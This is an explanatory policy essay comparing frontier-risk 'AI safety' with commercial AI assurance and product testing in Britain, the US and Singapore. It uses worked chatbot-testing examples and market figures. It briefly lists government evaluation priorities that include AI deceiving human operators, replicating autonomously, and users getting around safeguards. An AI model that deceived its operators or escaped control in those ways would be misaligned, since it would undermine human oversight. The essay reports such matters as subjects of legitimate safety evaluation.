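# Commercial testing companies and what policymakers mean by "AI safety"

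## What governments meant by AI safety in 2023, and what product testing is

AI safety is the study and prevention of harm from artificial intelligence. Since 2023 it has also been a branch of government policy, with its own summits, institutes and budgets. Officials use the phrase for two different jobs. One is to prevent severe, large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier risk. Examples include help with biological weapons, major cyberattacks and loss of human control. The other is product quality assurance (product QA), which means checking that a particular AI product, such as a bank's customer-service chatbot, works reliably enough for its buyer's intended use.

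Testing companies charge to test, audit or certify AI systems, or sell tools for doing so. They stand to gain business and status if governments treat product quality assurance as AI safety. People disagree about whether this interest has changed what governments mean by the term, and the answer depends largely on what governments meant by it at the start.

### Bletchley and the first institutes

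The British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives the purpose as identifying "next steps for the safe development of frontier AI". The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed a joint text, which the government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

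The declaration starts with AI already used in housing, employment, health and justice, and says that human rights, transparency, fairness, accountability, safety and privacy, among other concerns, need attention there. It then turns to frontier AI, saying that "particular safety risks" arise from general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day. The signatories worried about deliberate misuse and failures of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Their agenda for joint work dealt with frontier AI. The declaration therefore uses "safety" both for one of many concerns about existing AI and for its main subject, the risks of frontier AI.

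On the summit's last day, Britain turned its Frontier AI Taskforce, announced that April, into the AI Safety Institute. The institute's mission, according to its founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), is to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute is restricted to advanced AI, which includes highly capable general-purpose models and narrow systems with high potential for harm. But the paper defines AI safety broadly, as "the understanding, prevention, and mitigation of harms from AI". These harms can be deliberate or accidental, can affect one person or the whole world, and include "physical, psychological, social, or economic harms".

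Its priorities for early evaluations show the same spread:

- capabilities that could help malicious actors, for example in cybercrime, biology or chemistry;
- effects on society, including privacy harms, biased outputs and systemic discrimination;
- the strength of a system's safeguards and security;
- abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving human operators or replicating autonomously.

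In its launch announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the UK government promised tests for risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the remote possibility that people lose all control of AI. The institute's original purpose therefore covered more than catastrophic risks.

The founding paper set more modest aims for the evaluations, which the UK government hoped would lead to better-informed decisions and give early warning of the most concerning risks. The institute was not a regulator, and its evaluations were not pass/fail tests. It would not designate any system "safe" or take responsibility for decisions to release a model. From the start, it was also meant to "support and complement private sector efforts" and avoid competing with existing assurance and evaluation companies.

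The United States announced its own institute on 1 November 2023 and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. The announcement, the US Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), puts particular weight on "evaluating the most advanced AI models". The other tasks sound closer to ordinary standards work. The institute was to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, write standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and give researchers places to study both "emerging AI risks" and "known impacts". When NIST published the institute's strategy in May 2024, it rested on two principles: beneficial AI depends on AI safety, and AI safety depends on science. Neither principle settles which harms count. (Both governments have since taken "safety" out of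 their institutes' names; the British one is now the AI Security Institute.)

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compared the British and American institutes with the one Japan set up in February 2024. All three were government institutions built around technical staff. Their mandate covered the safety of advanced AI systems rather than AI policy in general, and they had no power to regulate. Evaluations were central to their work and informed their research, their contributions to standards and their cooperation with one another. But Britain had put around £100 million into its institute, while the American one had $10 million and about a dozen staff. Japan's had announced that it would do no research and development of its own.

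Araujo and colleagues define safety more narrowly than the British founding paper does. They take the declaration's passage on the frontier as the relevant definition, and argue that agencies responsible for particular sectors are better placed to handle AI's effects there. British practice in the first months fits their reading. The evaluations they list from the institute's May 2024 update covered cyberattacks, expert knowledge of chemistry and biology, autonomous action, and how easily users could get around safeguards. The list doesn't include bias or privacy, which were both among the founding priorities. Critics cited in the study objected that the usual test methods cover bias and fairness poorly, and that testing a model in isolation cannot show its effects where people use it. In 2023 and early 2024, then, Britain's stated definition of safety was considerably broader than what it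 tested. Anyone who claims that the term has widened since needs to specify whether they are comparing with the stated definition or with the testing.

### Assurance, standards, certification, accreditation

Britain already had a separate term for checking AI products. In a 2021 roadmap, two years before Bletchley, the UK government proposed a system of independent checks on AI, which it called AI assurance, modelled on those in financial reporting, product safety, quality management and cyber security. Its *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems. Product QA is the part of assurance that checks whether a given product works as intended. Assurance also covers matters such as whether a company complies with data protection law and who in the company is accountable for a bad decision.

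A hospital that wants a chatbot to answer questions about medicines could trust the supplier's claim that it works, or it could ask for evidence. That evidence is more useful if everyone agrees on what to measure. A standard is an agreed written specification against which someone can check a product, process or organisation. The British guidance states that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". For the chatbot, one standard might set the method for counting dosage errors, and another might set how many errors are acceptable.

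A testing company can then run the tests, which is third-party assessment if the company is neither the developer nor the hospital. Certification goes further and, in the UK government's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, means that an independent body attests that a product, service, organisation or individual has met objective standards of quality or performance. Accreditation gives people a reason to trust the certifier. An official body, which in Britain is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), assesses whether those who test, inspect and certify are competent and impartial, but does not examine the chatbot itself.

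For AI, much of this chain was still missing in late 2025. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) calls the quality of assurance goods and services "currently unclear" and reports that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of the existing certifications of competence in AI assurance. It considers certifying the individuals who do assurance, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting their firms, but leaves the certification of AI products out of scope. A buyer could not learn from an auditor's training certificate whether the chatbot's doses are correct.

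Some checks have no standard to test against. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (2021), the British government's team for AI assurance, distinguished compliance assurance, which includes certification, from risk assurance, which is open-ended and requires judgement about which risks to consider. Most frontier testing looks like risk assurance. The 2024 guidance nevertheless includes it under "assurance". According to the UK government, the Bletchley Declaration recommended that firms implement "assurance measures", but the declaration refers to safety testing, evaluations and "other appropriate measures", and never uses the word assurance. The government was extending the term "assurance" to frontier safety, which is the reverse of calling product checks "safety".

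### An older meaning of safety

Engineers and product regulators had their own definition of safety long before 2023. ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, publish a guide for people who draft standards. The current edition, *Safety aspects* (2014), defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". The first edition adopted a nearly identical definition from 1986, "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Under the guide, the drafter identifies the likely users, the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, then the hazards, and calls for changes until the remaining risk is one that society accepts in that setting.

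The guide also says not to confuse quality with safety, though a product may need quality requirements to stay safe. It advises against using "safe" as a label, because people take it as a promise of no risk, and recommends "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". The British institute is similarly cautious and refuses to call any AI system safe.

Given this history, it is unclear which side has changed the other's meaning of "safety". *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) blames AI technologists, arguing that they rely on an "altered and unfounded definition of safety" to promote frameworks that fall short of established military standards. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) makes a related complaint that AI builders equate safety with a system meeting its intent, although a system can meet a well-meant specification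 and still do harm. If working as intended is not safety, then much of the product QA that testing companies do is not safety either, even by the older engineering definition that might seem to favour it.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, ask which concept of AI safety would be best to have, regardless of the term's history. They argue that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. They reject limiting the field to catastrophic risks from future systems or treating it as a branch of safety engineering. Their definition includes a test for dangerous dosages but generally not a test for slow replies, even if the same company runs both. *AI Safety* (2024), written within months of Bletchley, found it unclear whether governments meant to include safety as quality control.

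### Four questions about one chatbot

Arguments over the word "safety" are easier to follow if we ask four things about any check: which harms it covers, whether it examines a general-purpose model by itself or a finished product built on one, who does the testing, and what people use the result for. The British guidance gives GPT-4 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system that uses it. Testing GPT-4 by itself is called model testing, while testing ChatGPT is called application testing.

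The hospital's chatbot could face three tests. In the first, a testing company asks the finished product several hundred medication questions and compares its doses with the hospital's own reference list. The hospital uses the error rate to decide whether to switch the chatbot on. In the second, the company's staff pose as patients and try to make the product reveal someone else's records, and the supplier uses what they find to repair it. In the third, specialists take the underlying model, without the hospital's instructions and filters, and measure how much it would help a person with limited training to make a dangerous pathogen. Government may need to do part of this work because, as the UK government argued in 2023, evaluations that touch national security require very sensitive knowledge. The result of this third test matters to the model's developer and to ministers, but very little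 to the hospital's purchasing department.

| Meaning of "safety" | Wrong dosage | Leaked record | Help with a pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier risk only | No | No | Yes |
| British founding definition, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Older engineering definition | Yes | Doubtful | Yes, if the misuse is reasonably foreseeable |
| Product QA | Yes | Yes, if privacy is a requirement | Rarely |

The leaked record fits the engineering definition poorly because it does not directly injure anyone's health or damage property. Japan's later definition, which includes fairness, privacy and transparency, does cover it. The 2023 definition in the British row covers all three harms, but the institute's remit was advanced AI and it had promised to leave room for private assurance firms, so it was not committed to checking hospital chatbots.

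A buyer can infer very little about one column from success in another. The finished chatbot may refuse every question about pathogens because the hospital has confined it to medicines, while the same model answers them for a customer who has set no limits of that kind. Conversely, a model with excellent safeguards against biological misuse can still misplace a decimal point.

### Three claims to keep apart

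The complaint that commercial testing has changed the meaning of AI safety contains three separate claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The mildest claim is that the term "AI safety" widened. Testing it would mean comparing texts from the same government or institute at two dates. The claim would be supported if the later text covered harms or systems that the earlier one left out, or used "safety" for work that officials used to call assurance. A recent document that mentions bias proves little, since the British paper of 2023 mentioned it too. A move from testing models to testing finished products would be better evidence. If a government keeps separate words for the two jobs or narrows its definition, that counts against the claim.

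It is much harder to establish that testing companies caused the widening. They profit from it, but so do others, and having a motive doesn't show that they caused it. Better evidence would be official text that repeats wording from a company's earlier proposal, or contracts and consultations that came before the change. A convincing case would also have to rule out the reverse, that officials created the demand for product checking and companies came to meet it. Governments had their own reasons to promote such checking. In the institute's founding paper, the British government already expected safety work to "pave the way for increased adoption" of advanced AI, and British assurance policy is older than the institute.

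The most important question is whether the wider meaning of "AI safety" helps or harms work on frontier risk. It would harm that work if money, staff or access to models moved from frontier evaluations to product checks, or if officials accepted a product certificate as reassurance about catastrophic misuse. It would help if it led to trained testers, accredited laboratories or legal duties that frontier evaluators could use, or if it won support from politicians who would never have funded work on catastrophe alone. It may also change very little, with the same people running the same tests under a new name.

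## Britain builds a market for AI assurance

In 2021, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), the British government body that later became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, published *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem*. The roadmap proposed AI assurance and set out a plan for a new industry. In it, officials imagined established professional firms and start-ups verifying whether AI systems "do what they claim, in the way they claim". British officials have publicly revised the plan several times since, so their documents can be compared by date to test the claims about "AI safety".

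The reasoning was mostly economic. A company that cannot tell whether a system works will hesitate to buy it, so reliable evidence should lead more companies to use AI. Ministers wanted private firms to supply the evidence, as a "market-based complement" to regulation. They also wanted the industry for its own sake. British cyber security employed 43,000 people in 2019 and added nearly £4 billion to the economy, and CDEI thought AI assurance could be worth billions if it grew the same way. In the longer version of the roadmap, the UK government also pointed to 890 firms in data assurance, a neighbouring trade. The consultancy Frontier Economics had helped produce that figure by searching the web for businesses' descriptions of their own services, a method it outlines in Frontier Economics' *What do we know about the data assurance market in the UK?*

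CDEI wanted a thriving industry within five years, by December 2026. It said the industry lacked customers who ask for evidence, firms competing to supply it, standards, a trusted profession, regulators who write checkable requirements, and independent researchers. In 2021, customers mostly worried about their reputations, and the few existing services mostly catered to developers.

In this plan, being "safe" is one property of a working product. CDEI explained "work as intended" as effective, accurate, reliable or safe, and its questions for buyers covered robustness, bias, privacy, security and compliance with the law. It compared assurance to food labels and quality checks in aviation, and did not mention severe harm from general-purpose models. British officials had therefore linked product checking with ordinary safety by 2021, so testing companies' lobbying after 2023 cannot explain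 the link.

### What a count of 524 firms can show

Less than three weeks after Bletchley, the government awarded Frontier Economics a contract worth £159,725, apparently to measure the market. The notice on Contracts Finder (2023), the government's register of contracts, already states the aim of a "globally leading" British assurance industry. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the results a year later in *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024). Frontier estimated that 524 firms in Britain supplied AI assurance and employed 12,572 people. It put their gross value added, the value of what they produce minus the goods and services used to produce it, at £1.01 billion.

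| Type of supplier | Firms | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised AI assurance companies | 84 | 16% |
| AI developers | 225 | 43% |
| Diversified firms | 182 | 35% |
| In-house adopters | 33 | 6% |

Only the 84 specialised companies have assurance at the core of their business, and they account for £0.36 billion of the total. Diversified firms sell assurance alongside other things, as a general consultancy might. Many British businesses do some commercial work under the name of assurance, but the count includes advice and training as well as technical tools, so it doesn't show how many could independently test the hospital's chatbot. A firm that helps a bank write its AI policy counts towards the same total as one that attacks the bank's chatbot to find its weaknesses. The breakdown also doesn't separate frontier testing from checks on recruitment software.

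Developers form the largest group because, as DSIT explains, they can see inside their own models and outside firms often can't. But the 35 people in DSIT's focus groups felt that assurance from a profit-motivated developer alone would not be trustworthy.

The specialised group seems to have grown quickly from the 17 companies a government study found in 2023, though part of the increase may come from the two studies defining the group differently. Demand is even harder to estimate. Frontier put the gap between suppliers' turnover and what customers might spend at between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion. In a separate survey of 1,347 business leaders, 98% knew of risk assessments and 94% of performance testing, but only 35% had heard of red teaming, a staple of evaluating frontier AI models in which testers deliberately attack a system.

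Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market* projects that the market would reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing at roughly the rate of the previous five years, "even if many of the current market barriers persist". That implies growth of about 18.5% a year from 2024. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the market could pass the same sum "if action is taken", although Frontier's projection did not depend on new policy.

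The UK government's 2025 roadmap raised the forecast to £18.8 billion, assuming Britain removes barriers to widespread AI adoption. Growth would have to average about 30% a year. The roadmap gives no method for the new figure. Its foreword repeats the count of 524 firms, but its introduction says the 2024 analysis found 161 "UK-based assurance firms". The roadmap does not explain the difference.

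These figures have since become associated with frontier safety. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the £1 billion and 12,500 jobs to an ecosystem that grew up around the AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) and the Bletchley summit, including the think tank GovAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research. They also bring the forecast of nearly £20 billion forward to 2030. The dates don't fit, because Frontier's contract ended in March 2024, when the institute was four months old. Frontier's count also excluded non-profit and research organisations, and most of the billion pounds came from firms that do assurance as a sideline.

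### Where "safety" and "assurance" merge

The clearest British case of "safety" being used to mean assurance is in the 2024 report. DSIT promised to explore ways of growing "the domestic AI safety market", possibly through grants or capital investment. The promise comes at the end of a passage on cooperation between the government's assurance team and the AI Safety Institute, in which DSIT also pledged more money for the institute's grants for research on systemic safety. "AI safety market" could mean the whole assurance industry or only the suppliers of techniques for advanced systems. DSIT clearly uses "safe" in a broad sense elsewhere in the report, where it names bias, privacy and job losses as risks that Britain must reduce to ensure "safe development". Frontier's summary goes further and describes assurance as evidence that an AI system "is safe".

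DSIT still treated the most powerful systems separately, repeating the government's plan for binding requirements on the handful of companies that build them. It presented assurance as useful under any set of rules.

The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, which the investor Matt Clifford wrote for ministers and they published in January 2025, also distinguishes frontier-minded research from product testing. Its recommendation for the institute concerns model evaluations and research. A different recommendation, on assurance, proposes funding for both kinds of work but describes them separately. It asks for an expansion of the institute's safety grants and for government-backed tools to check whether systems "perform as claimed and work as intended".

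By September 2025 the government was writing mainly about trust, adoption and growth. The roadmap's foreword ends with a hope for "safe and responsible AI", but the statement to Parliament on the same day promises "secure and trusted AI" (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2025). The government also distinguished the institute, which studies security risks from advanced AI, from assurance, which covers everyone who builds, supplies or uses AI.

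The roadmap's AI Assurance Innovation Fund crosses that boundary. It offered £11 million for new ways to find and address risks from "high-capability AI systems". The government's reasoning would fit in a frontier safety document. It thought AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks was increasingly likely to arrive soon, and that assurance firms were not ready for it. The roadmap moved the official vocabulary further from "safety" while directing assurance money towards frontier systems, so a comparison of wording alone would miss its focus on frontier risks.

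Ministers still use the terms "safety" and "assurance" together when they speak about the industry in general. In early 2026 a peer asked the government about start-ups in "AI safety and governance technologies". The minister's reply, in Parallel Parliament's *New Businesses* (2026), praised "AI safety, governance and assurance technologies" and cited a new measurement centre as support for them. In June 2026 *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, from BCS, the professional body for people who work in IT, defined assurance as checking that systems are "trustworthy, safe, secure and working as intended". This is close to CDEI's 2021 definition, which also treated safety as one quality of a good product. On this record, British officials came closest to relabelling assurance as AI safety in 2024 and largely stopped doing so afterwards.

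### How good are the checks?

In 2024 DSIT conceded that Britain had no system for checking whether assurance products find or reduce harm. Its main evidence came from the World Privacy Forum, a research group, which had found that more than 38% of the AI governance tools it assessed mention, recommend or incorporate problematic metrics that could cause harm. Ten months later the UK government wrote that "as much as 38%" of such tools "may utilise" harmful metrics. The original figure includes tools that only mention such a metric, but a reader of the later version would assume that they use one. Neither document gives the number of tools in the sample or shows that any came from firms selling assurance in Britain. The finding is good reason to doubt tools that nobody has checked, but it is not a failure rate for the 524 firms.

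Auditors also struggle to get information about the systems they audit. Companies hold back training data and model details because they fear losing commercial secrets or don't know what an auditor needs. The government draws here on *Code and conduct*, an interview-based report on third-party auditing from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. One possible remedy is the secure enclave, a protected computing environment in which an evaluator can examine a system while its owner's data stays private. The AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted secure enclaves for frontier testing. If ordinary auditors adopted them, frontier work would be helping product QA, although supporters of a wider "AI safety" usually promise help in the other direction.

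Skills are the other weakness. Research by the Alan Turing Institute for the roadmap found that auditors need to understand a system's effects on society as well as its technical compliance. Existing courses are expensive and teach auditors little they can use, so firms train people themselves.

### Three ways to vouch for a tester

The roadmap describes three ways of showing buyers whom to trust. For the hospital's chatbot, professional certification or registration would show that the person testing it has the right skills. Process certification would put a quality mark on her method, such as the procedure for counting dosage errors. Accreditation would show that the company employing her can be trusted.

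The UK government chose to start with the profession. It judged the market too young for the alternatives, mainly because both depend on technical standards that are new or unfinished. Certifying a process could suggest that experts agree on the best method when they do not, and make it harder for a firm to improve its method later. Certification could also shut out small firms. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, approval takes six months to a year on average, and the cost has deterred many companies. Assurance work is also often bespoke, so one job may combine several processes that would each need a certificate.

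Assurance firms were hard to accredit because their work varies so much. A company that trains boards of directors and one that measures bias in medical scans have little in common for an accreditor to assess. The government thought it most practical for now to check how firms manage their work. UKAS was already piloting accreditation for bodies that certify companies against the management standard ISO/IEC 42001.

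The government accepted that it was too early for a regulated professional body with binding standards for AI assurance. It planned to start with a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a map of the information that auditors need. Formal certification or registration would follow, and could begin with auditing because it is relatively mature. The government's model was the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets a standard of competence for cyber security professionals.

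The government did not explain why it left out certificates for AI products themselves, saying only that its approach would complement a product scheme "should a regime emerge". Its objections to certifying processes suggest a reason, which is that experts cannot certify that a chatbot passed a test if they have not settled how to test it. The decision leaves a gap for ordinary buyers. Chris Philp, the minister who introduced the 2021 plan, had spoken of "kitemarking" AI in the way other sectors mark their products, and participants in DSIT's focus groups looked for that sort of shortcut. The gap has an advantage for work on frontier risk, because as long as the state backs no product certificate, nobody can mistake one for official reassurance about catastrophic misuse.

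### The innovation fund and the Centre for AI Measurement

The government intended to open the first round of the £11 million fund to applicants in spring 2026. In January, however, it decided to award a four-year contract for a Centre for AI Measurement to the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the national institute for measurement. The contract is worth £10.5 million before tax and runs from April 2026 to March 2030, according to the notice on Find a Tender (2026), where the government publishes its larger contracts. The notice says officials awarded the contract without competition because they saw no reasonable alternative on technical grounds.

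techUK, the technology industry's trade association, says in *One year on* that the Centre is there to deliver the fund's objectives. The contract is nearly as large as the fund, so most of the money has apparently gone to one public laboratory rather than to firms competing for grants. Some may still reach firms, since NPL has advertised future "funding and support opportunities" through the Centre.

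The contract keeps both parts of the roadmap's approach. Its terms on Find a Tender require the Centre to research evaluation methods "with a focus on highly capable AI systems" and to help industry develop and validate new assurance products. When NPL (2026) announced the Centre, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that businesses needed trusted tools to assess the "safety and effectiveness" of emerging systems. Medicines regulators also assess drugs for safety and effectiveness, and the phrase applies more naturally to the hospital's chatbot than to loss of human control.

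NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, the programme for the opening on 10 November 2026, describes the scientific task as defining what a test measures and quantifying the uncertainty in its results. Suppose the hospital's chatbot gives 6 wrong doses in 300 test questions. The measured error rate is 2%, but with so few questions the true rate could plausibly be between about 1% and 4%. The range holds only if the test questions resemble those real patients ask. The computer scientist Tom Crick similarly writes in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* (2026) that a buyer needs to know the conditions of a test and how far its results apply to the buyer's own setting. The same statistics apply to a frontier evaluation that counts how often a model gives useful help with a pathogen, so better methods could serve both kinds of testing.

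It is not yet clear how far the Centre will pursue frontier work. It asked for evidence until 9 October 2026 to help it decide which testing problems to take up first. The launch programme listed a deputy director of the AI Security Institute on the measurement science panel. For the assurance industry panel, it listed speakers from techUK, Frontier Economics, the Tony Blair Institute and Advai, a London company that tests AI systems.

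### Did firms lead the government?

BCS has the best claim to have influenced the policy. It had called for a register of assurance professionals, and the government cited that call as a sign that the market was ready for one. When the government chose this route in its roadmap, BCS welcomed the decision as a reflection of its members' "long-standing recommendations". BCS now chairs the consortium that is building the profession. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists UKAS, NPL, the British Standards Institution and the Ada Lovelace Institute among the core members. An advisory group under techUK represents industry. Its stated purpose, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), is to embed the voice of "the companies building, buying and deploying AI" throughout the work.

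In 2021 CDEI had already made professionalisation a priority and planned to explore pilots with UKAS, BCS and the accountants' institute, ICAEW. The government had therefore included BCS in its plans four years before it cited BCS as evidence of demand. BCS represents IT professionals and stands to gain from a register, but it isn't a testing company. Its success shows influence over who may call themselves qualified, but not that anyone persuaded ministers to change the meaning of AI safety.

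Frontier Economics also influenced policy. It proposed measures in five areas: awareness, incentives for uptake, accreditation, research funding and consortiums. The government later acted on most of them. But much of this was already in CDEI's 2021 list, and officials had set the goal of a world-leading industry before they hired Frontier. At least one official has moved from government to the consultancy. NPL's launch programme lists Emily Campbell-Ratcliffe, who led assurance work at DSIT, as Frontier's director of AI assurance. Such a move gives a consultancy access and expertise, but this one happened too late to explain a policy from 2021.

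The influence of testing companies is harder to trace. The UK government consulted assurance providers at a roundtable on the skills auditors need, and held other roundtables with industry, regulators and standards bodies. The roadmap doesn't record who asked for what, so it is unclear whether firms changed officials' minds. Outside pressure for funding is better documented. Social Market Foundation's *Assuring growth* (2024) asked ministers to spend £10 million of the safety institute's budget on assurance start-ups, more than a year before the £11 million fund. The sums are similar, but the think tank wanted to take the money from frontier testing, which the roadmap doesn't propose.

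On balance, the government made this market, and professional and trade bodies then gained a large say in its rules. Officials set the goal, paid for the research that measured the market, and provided public money because, as they wrote in 2025, market incentives to invest in new methods were weak. Their motive was to spread AI through the economy. The consortium began work in June 2026 as part of a package that, according to techUK's *Chancellor's AI Adoption Summit and Government's AI Adoption Package* (2026), aimed to make Britain the fastest adopter of AI in the G7.

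This market may not stay separate from frontier testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the AI Security Institute to play a central role in the assurance industry by developing its free evaluation software into a common standard and helping to set requirements for firms that test systems in critical infrastructure. They accept that this would require a political decision to widen the institute's remit. They also warn against overstretching its technical staff, who also evaluate frontier models before release.

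## Singapore tests company chatbots as an AI safety programme

On 10 February 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, a successor to the Bletchley meeting, Singapore announced three "new AI safety initiatives". The first paired companies that sell AI testing with companies deploying AI products. According to the digital ministry's press release, *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* (MDDI, 2025), one of its aims was to "grow the local and international third-party AI assurance markets". Singapore presented this as safety work, whereas Britain, which was building a similar market, mostly called it assurance.

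The label "AI safety" seems to have been new for this work. In 2024 the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the agency that promotes and regulates Singapore's digital industries, issued a nine-part framework for governing generative AI that listed "testing and assurance" separately from "safety and alignment R&D". IMDA places its later guide to product testing under "testing and assurance", according to its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). So within about a year the government was using "AI safety" for work that it had filed under assurance. The framework's headings don't define the terms, and IMDA may always have thought that testing served safety, but this is still better evidence that the term widened than anything in the British record after 2024.

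### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

IMDA ran the first initiative, the Global AI Assurance Pilot, with its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation. By May 2025 they had matched 17 companies and public bodies with 16 testing firms, from Singapore and eight other places. The products came from ten industries, including banking and healthcare. Twelve products served an organisation's own staff, and five served outside users.

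The pilot's rules kept it close to commercial practice. Each product had to use at least one large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots, or a model that also handles other media such as images. The product had to be in use or intended for use, which excluded experiments. The tests had to be technical, so a review of a company's procedures didn't count. An outside organisation had to test the finished application, not just the underlying model.

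The AI Verify Foundation's reasoning in *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* was mainly economic. It argued that generative AI would change the economy only if hospitals, banks and utilities adopted it at scale, and that they needed more reliable products than a general-purpose model alone can provide. It considered work on model safety "necessary, but not sufficient". The Foundation therefore called for a shift from "the Safety of Foundation Models" towards "the Reliability of the end-to-end Systems or Applications" that contain them.

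Here the Foundation used "safety" only for models and called the quality of products "reliability". The people running the pilot described it as a move beyond safety, while the ministry announced it as safety work. The disagreement is easy to miss because both wanted the same tests.

Companies cared most about accuracy, the rules of their own industry, and harmful content. According to the AI Verify Foundation, they seldom used off-the-shelf test questions except to check public-facing products for harmful content. The testing company AIDX Tech gave a reason after testing a public health chatbot: fixed question sets cannot capture how a product behaves in its own setting (AI Verify Foundation, *AIDX x Synapxe*, 2025). Two firms generated their own tests for the visitor chatbot at Changi Airport. One attacked the chatbot automatically and mapped its responses, and the other simulated users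 (AI Verify Foundation, *AskMax*, 2025).

### An airline's search assistant

IMDA also worked with Singapore Airlines and the testing company Resaro on an exercise outside the 17 cases. The search assistant on the airline's public website answers travel questions using a method called retrieval-augmented generation. When a customer types a question, the software looks for matching passages in the airline's documents and passes them to a language model, which writes the answer. The software can fetch the wrong passages, or the model can add something that the passages don't contain.

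The partners first listed five risks: inaccurate answers, offensive answers, biased answers, leaks of private data, and manipulation by hostile users. They then weighed how severe and how likely each was, given the safeguards already in place, such as the safety instructions the airline had placed before and after the customer's question. They decided to test for inaccurate and incomplete answers. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* explains that the airline could lose money or damage its reputation if the assistant misinformed someone about travel requirements.

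Resaro and the airline assembled 2,800 test questions. A language model generated about two thirds of them. The rest were the airline's own, which Resaro altered with misspellings and synonyms to imitate real customers.

To score an answer, Resaro used a language model to break it into separate claims, and did the same with the correct answer. Suppose the correct answer says that a traveller needs a visa, a passport valid for six months, a return ticket and proof of funds. The assistant mentions the visa and the passport, then invents a vaccination rule. A second use of a language model, as judge, would find that two of the assistant's three claims are correct, a precision of 0.67. It would also find that the assistant gave two of the four facts it should have given, a recall of 0.5. Resaro combined the two measures in an F1 score:

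F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The score of 0.57 here shows that the answer is poor but not why, so Resaro also checked the documents that the software had fetched. If one of them contains the vaccination rule, the assistant repeated it from there; otherwise the model made it up. Two further measures showed whether the software had fetched irrelevant documents or missed necessary ones.

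Resaro published the method but not the airline's scores, and said that each organisation must set its own pass mark. It acknowledged that the scoring counted every claim equally, so leaving out the visa lowered the score no more than leaving out a trivial detail. It also acknowledged that the scoring didn't account for the fact that a language model may answer the same question differently the next time.

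### A hospital's colonoscopy reports

Changi General, a large public hospital, has taken part in the programme twice. Its more recent product is a chatbot that junior doctors use to look up diagnoses, treatments and doses. AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes its first product in detail, a tool that reads doctors' colonoscopy reports and laboratory reports on tissue. The tool picks out eight facts, such as the number and size of polyps, and recommends follow-up under American guidelines. The hospital hoped to eventually use it without a person checking every summary.

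A wrong fact could therefore delay an examination. The hospital also worried that a summary might depart from the guidelines, and it doubted the automatic quality score it had been using.

The consultancy SoftServe tested the application on about 100 anonymised past reports, for which the hospital's experts had supplied the right answers. It compared the application's eight facts and its recommendation with those of the experts. SoftServe also wrote the guidelines out as rules in ordinary computer code, so that a program could work out which recommendation follows from a given set of facts, without a second language model acting as judge. It also checked for contradictions, such as giving a size for the largest adenoma when none were found. The exercise took the two organisations about 30 hours of staff time.

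The scores are confidential, but the hospital and SoftServe shared some lessons. The application sometimes made the right recommendation after getting a fact wrong, so checking only the recommendations would miss some errors. For example, a patient may need an early follow-up for two reasons, such as having many polyps and one large one. An application that misreads the large polyp's size would still get the date right, but it might get the date wrong for a patient with a single large polyp.

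SoftServe also thought that extracting the facts one at a time was much more accurate than extracting them all at once. But the case study describes the facts extracted one at a time as the reference answers, so the comparison may be partly circular. The 100 reports were too few to cover the variety of real ones, and even a perfect score on them would be compatible with an error rate of almost 3%.

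The two tests are technically similar, but only the hospital's clearly concerns safety in the older engineering sense, because a late colonoscopy, unlike a wrong answer about luggage, can injure someone. Singapore's programme includes both kinds of product, along with tools for anti-money-laundering checks and rewriting computer code, so whether "safety" is a fair description depends on the product.

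### Five risks and a self-set pass mark

IMDA turned the pilot's lessons into a voluntary guide, the Starter Kit. The draft it released for comment in 2025 had "safety testing" in its title, according to *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*, an article on the website of EDB, Singapore's investment agency. The final version, published in January 2026, is about testing for "safety and reliability", which describes the contents more accurately. It covers five risks. The hospital examples in this table are illustrations.

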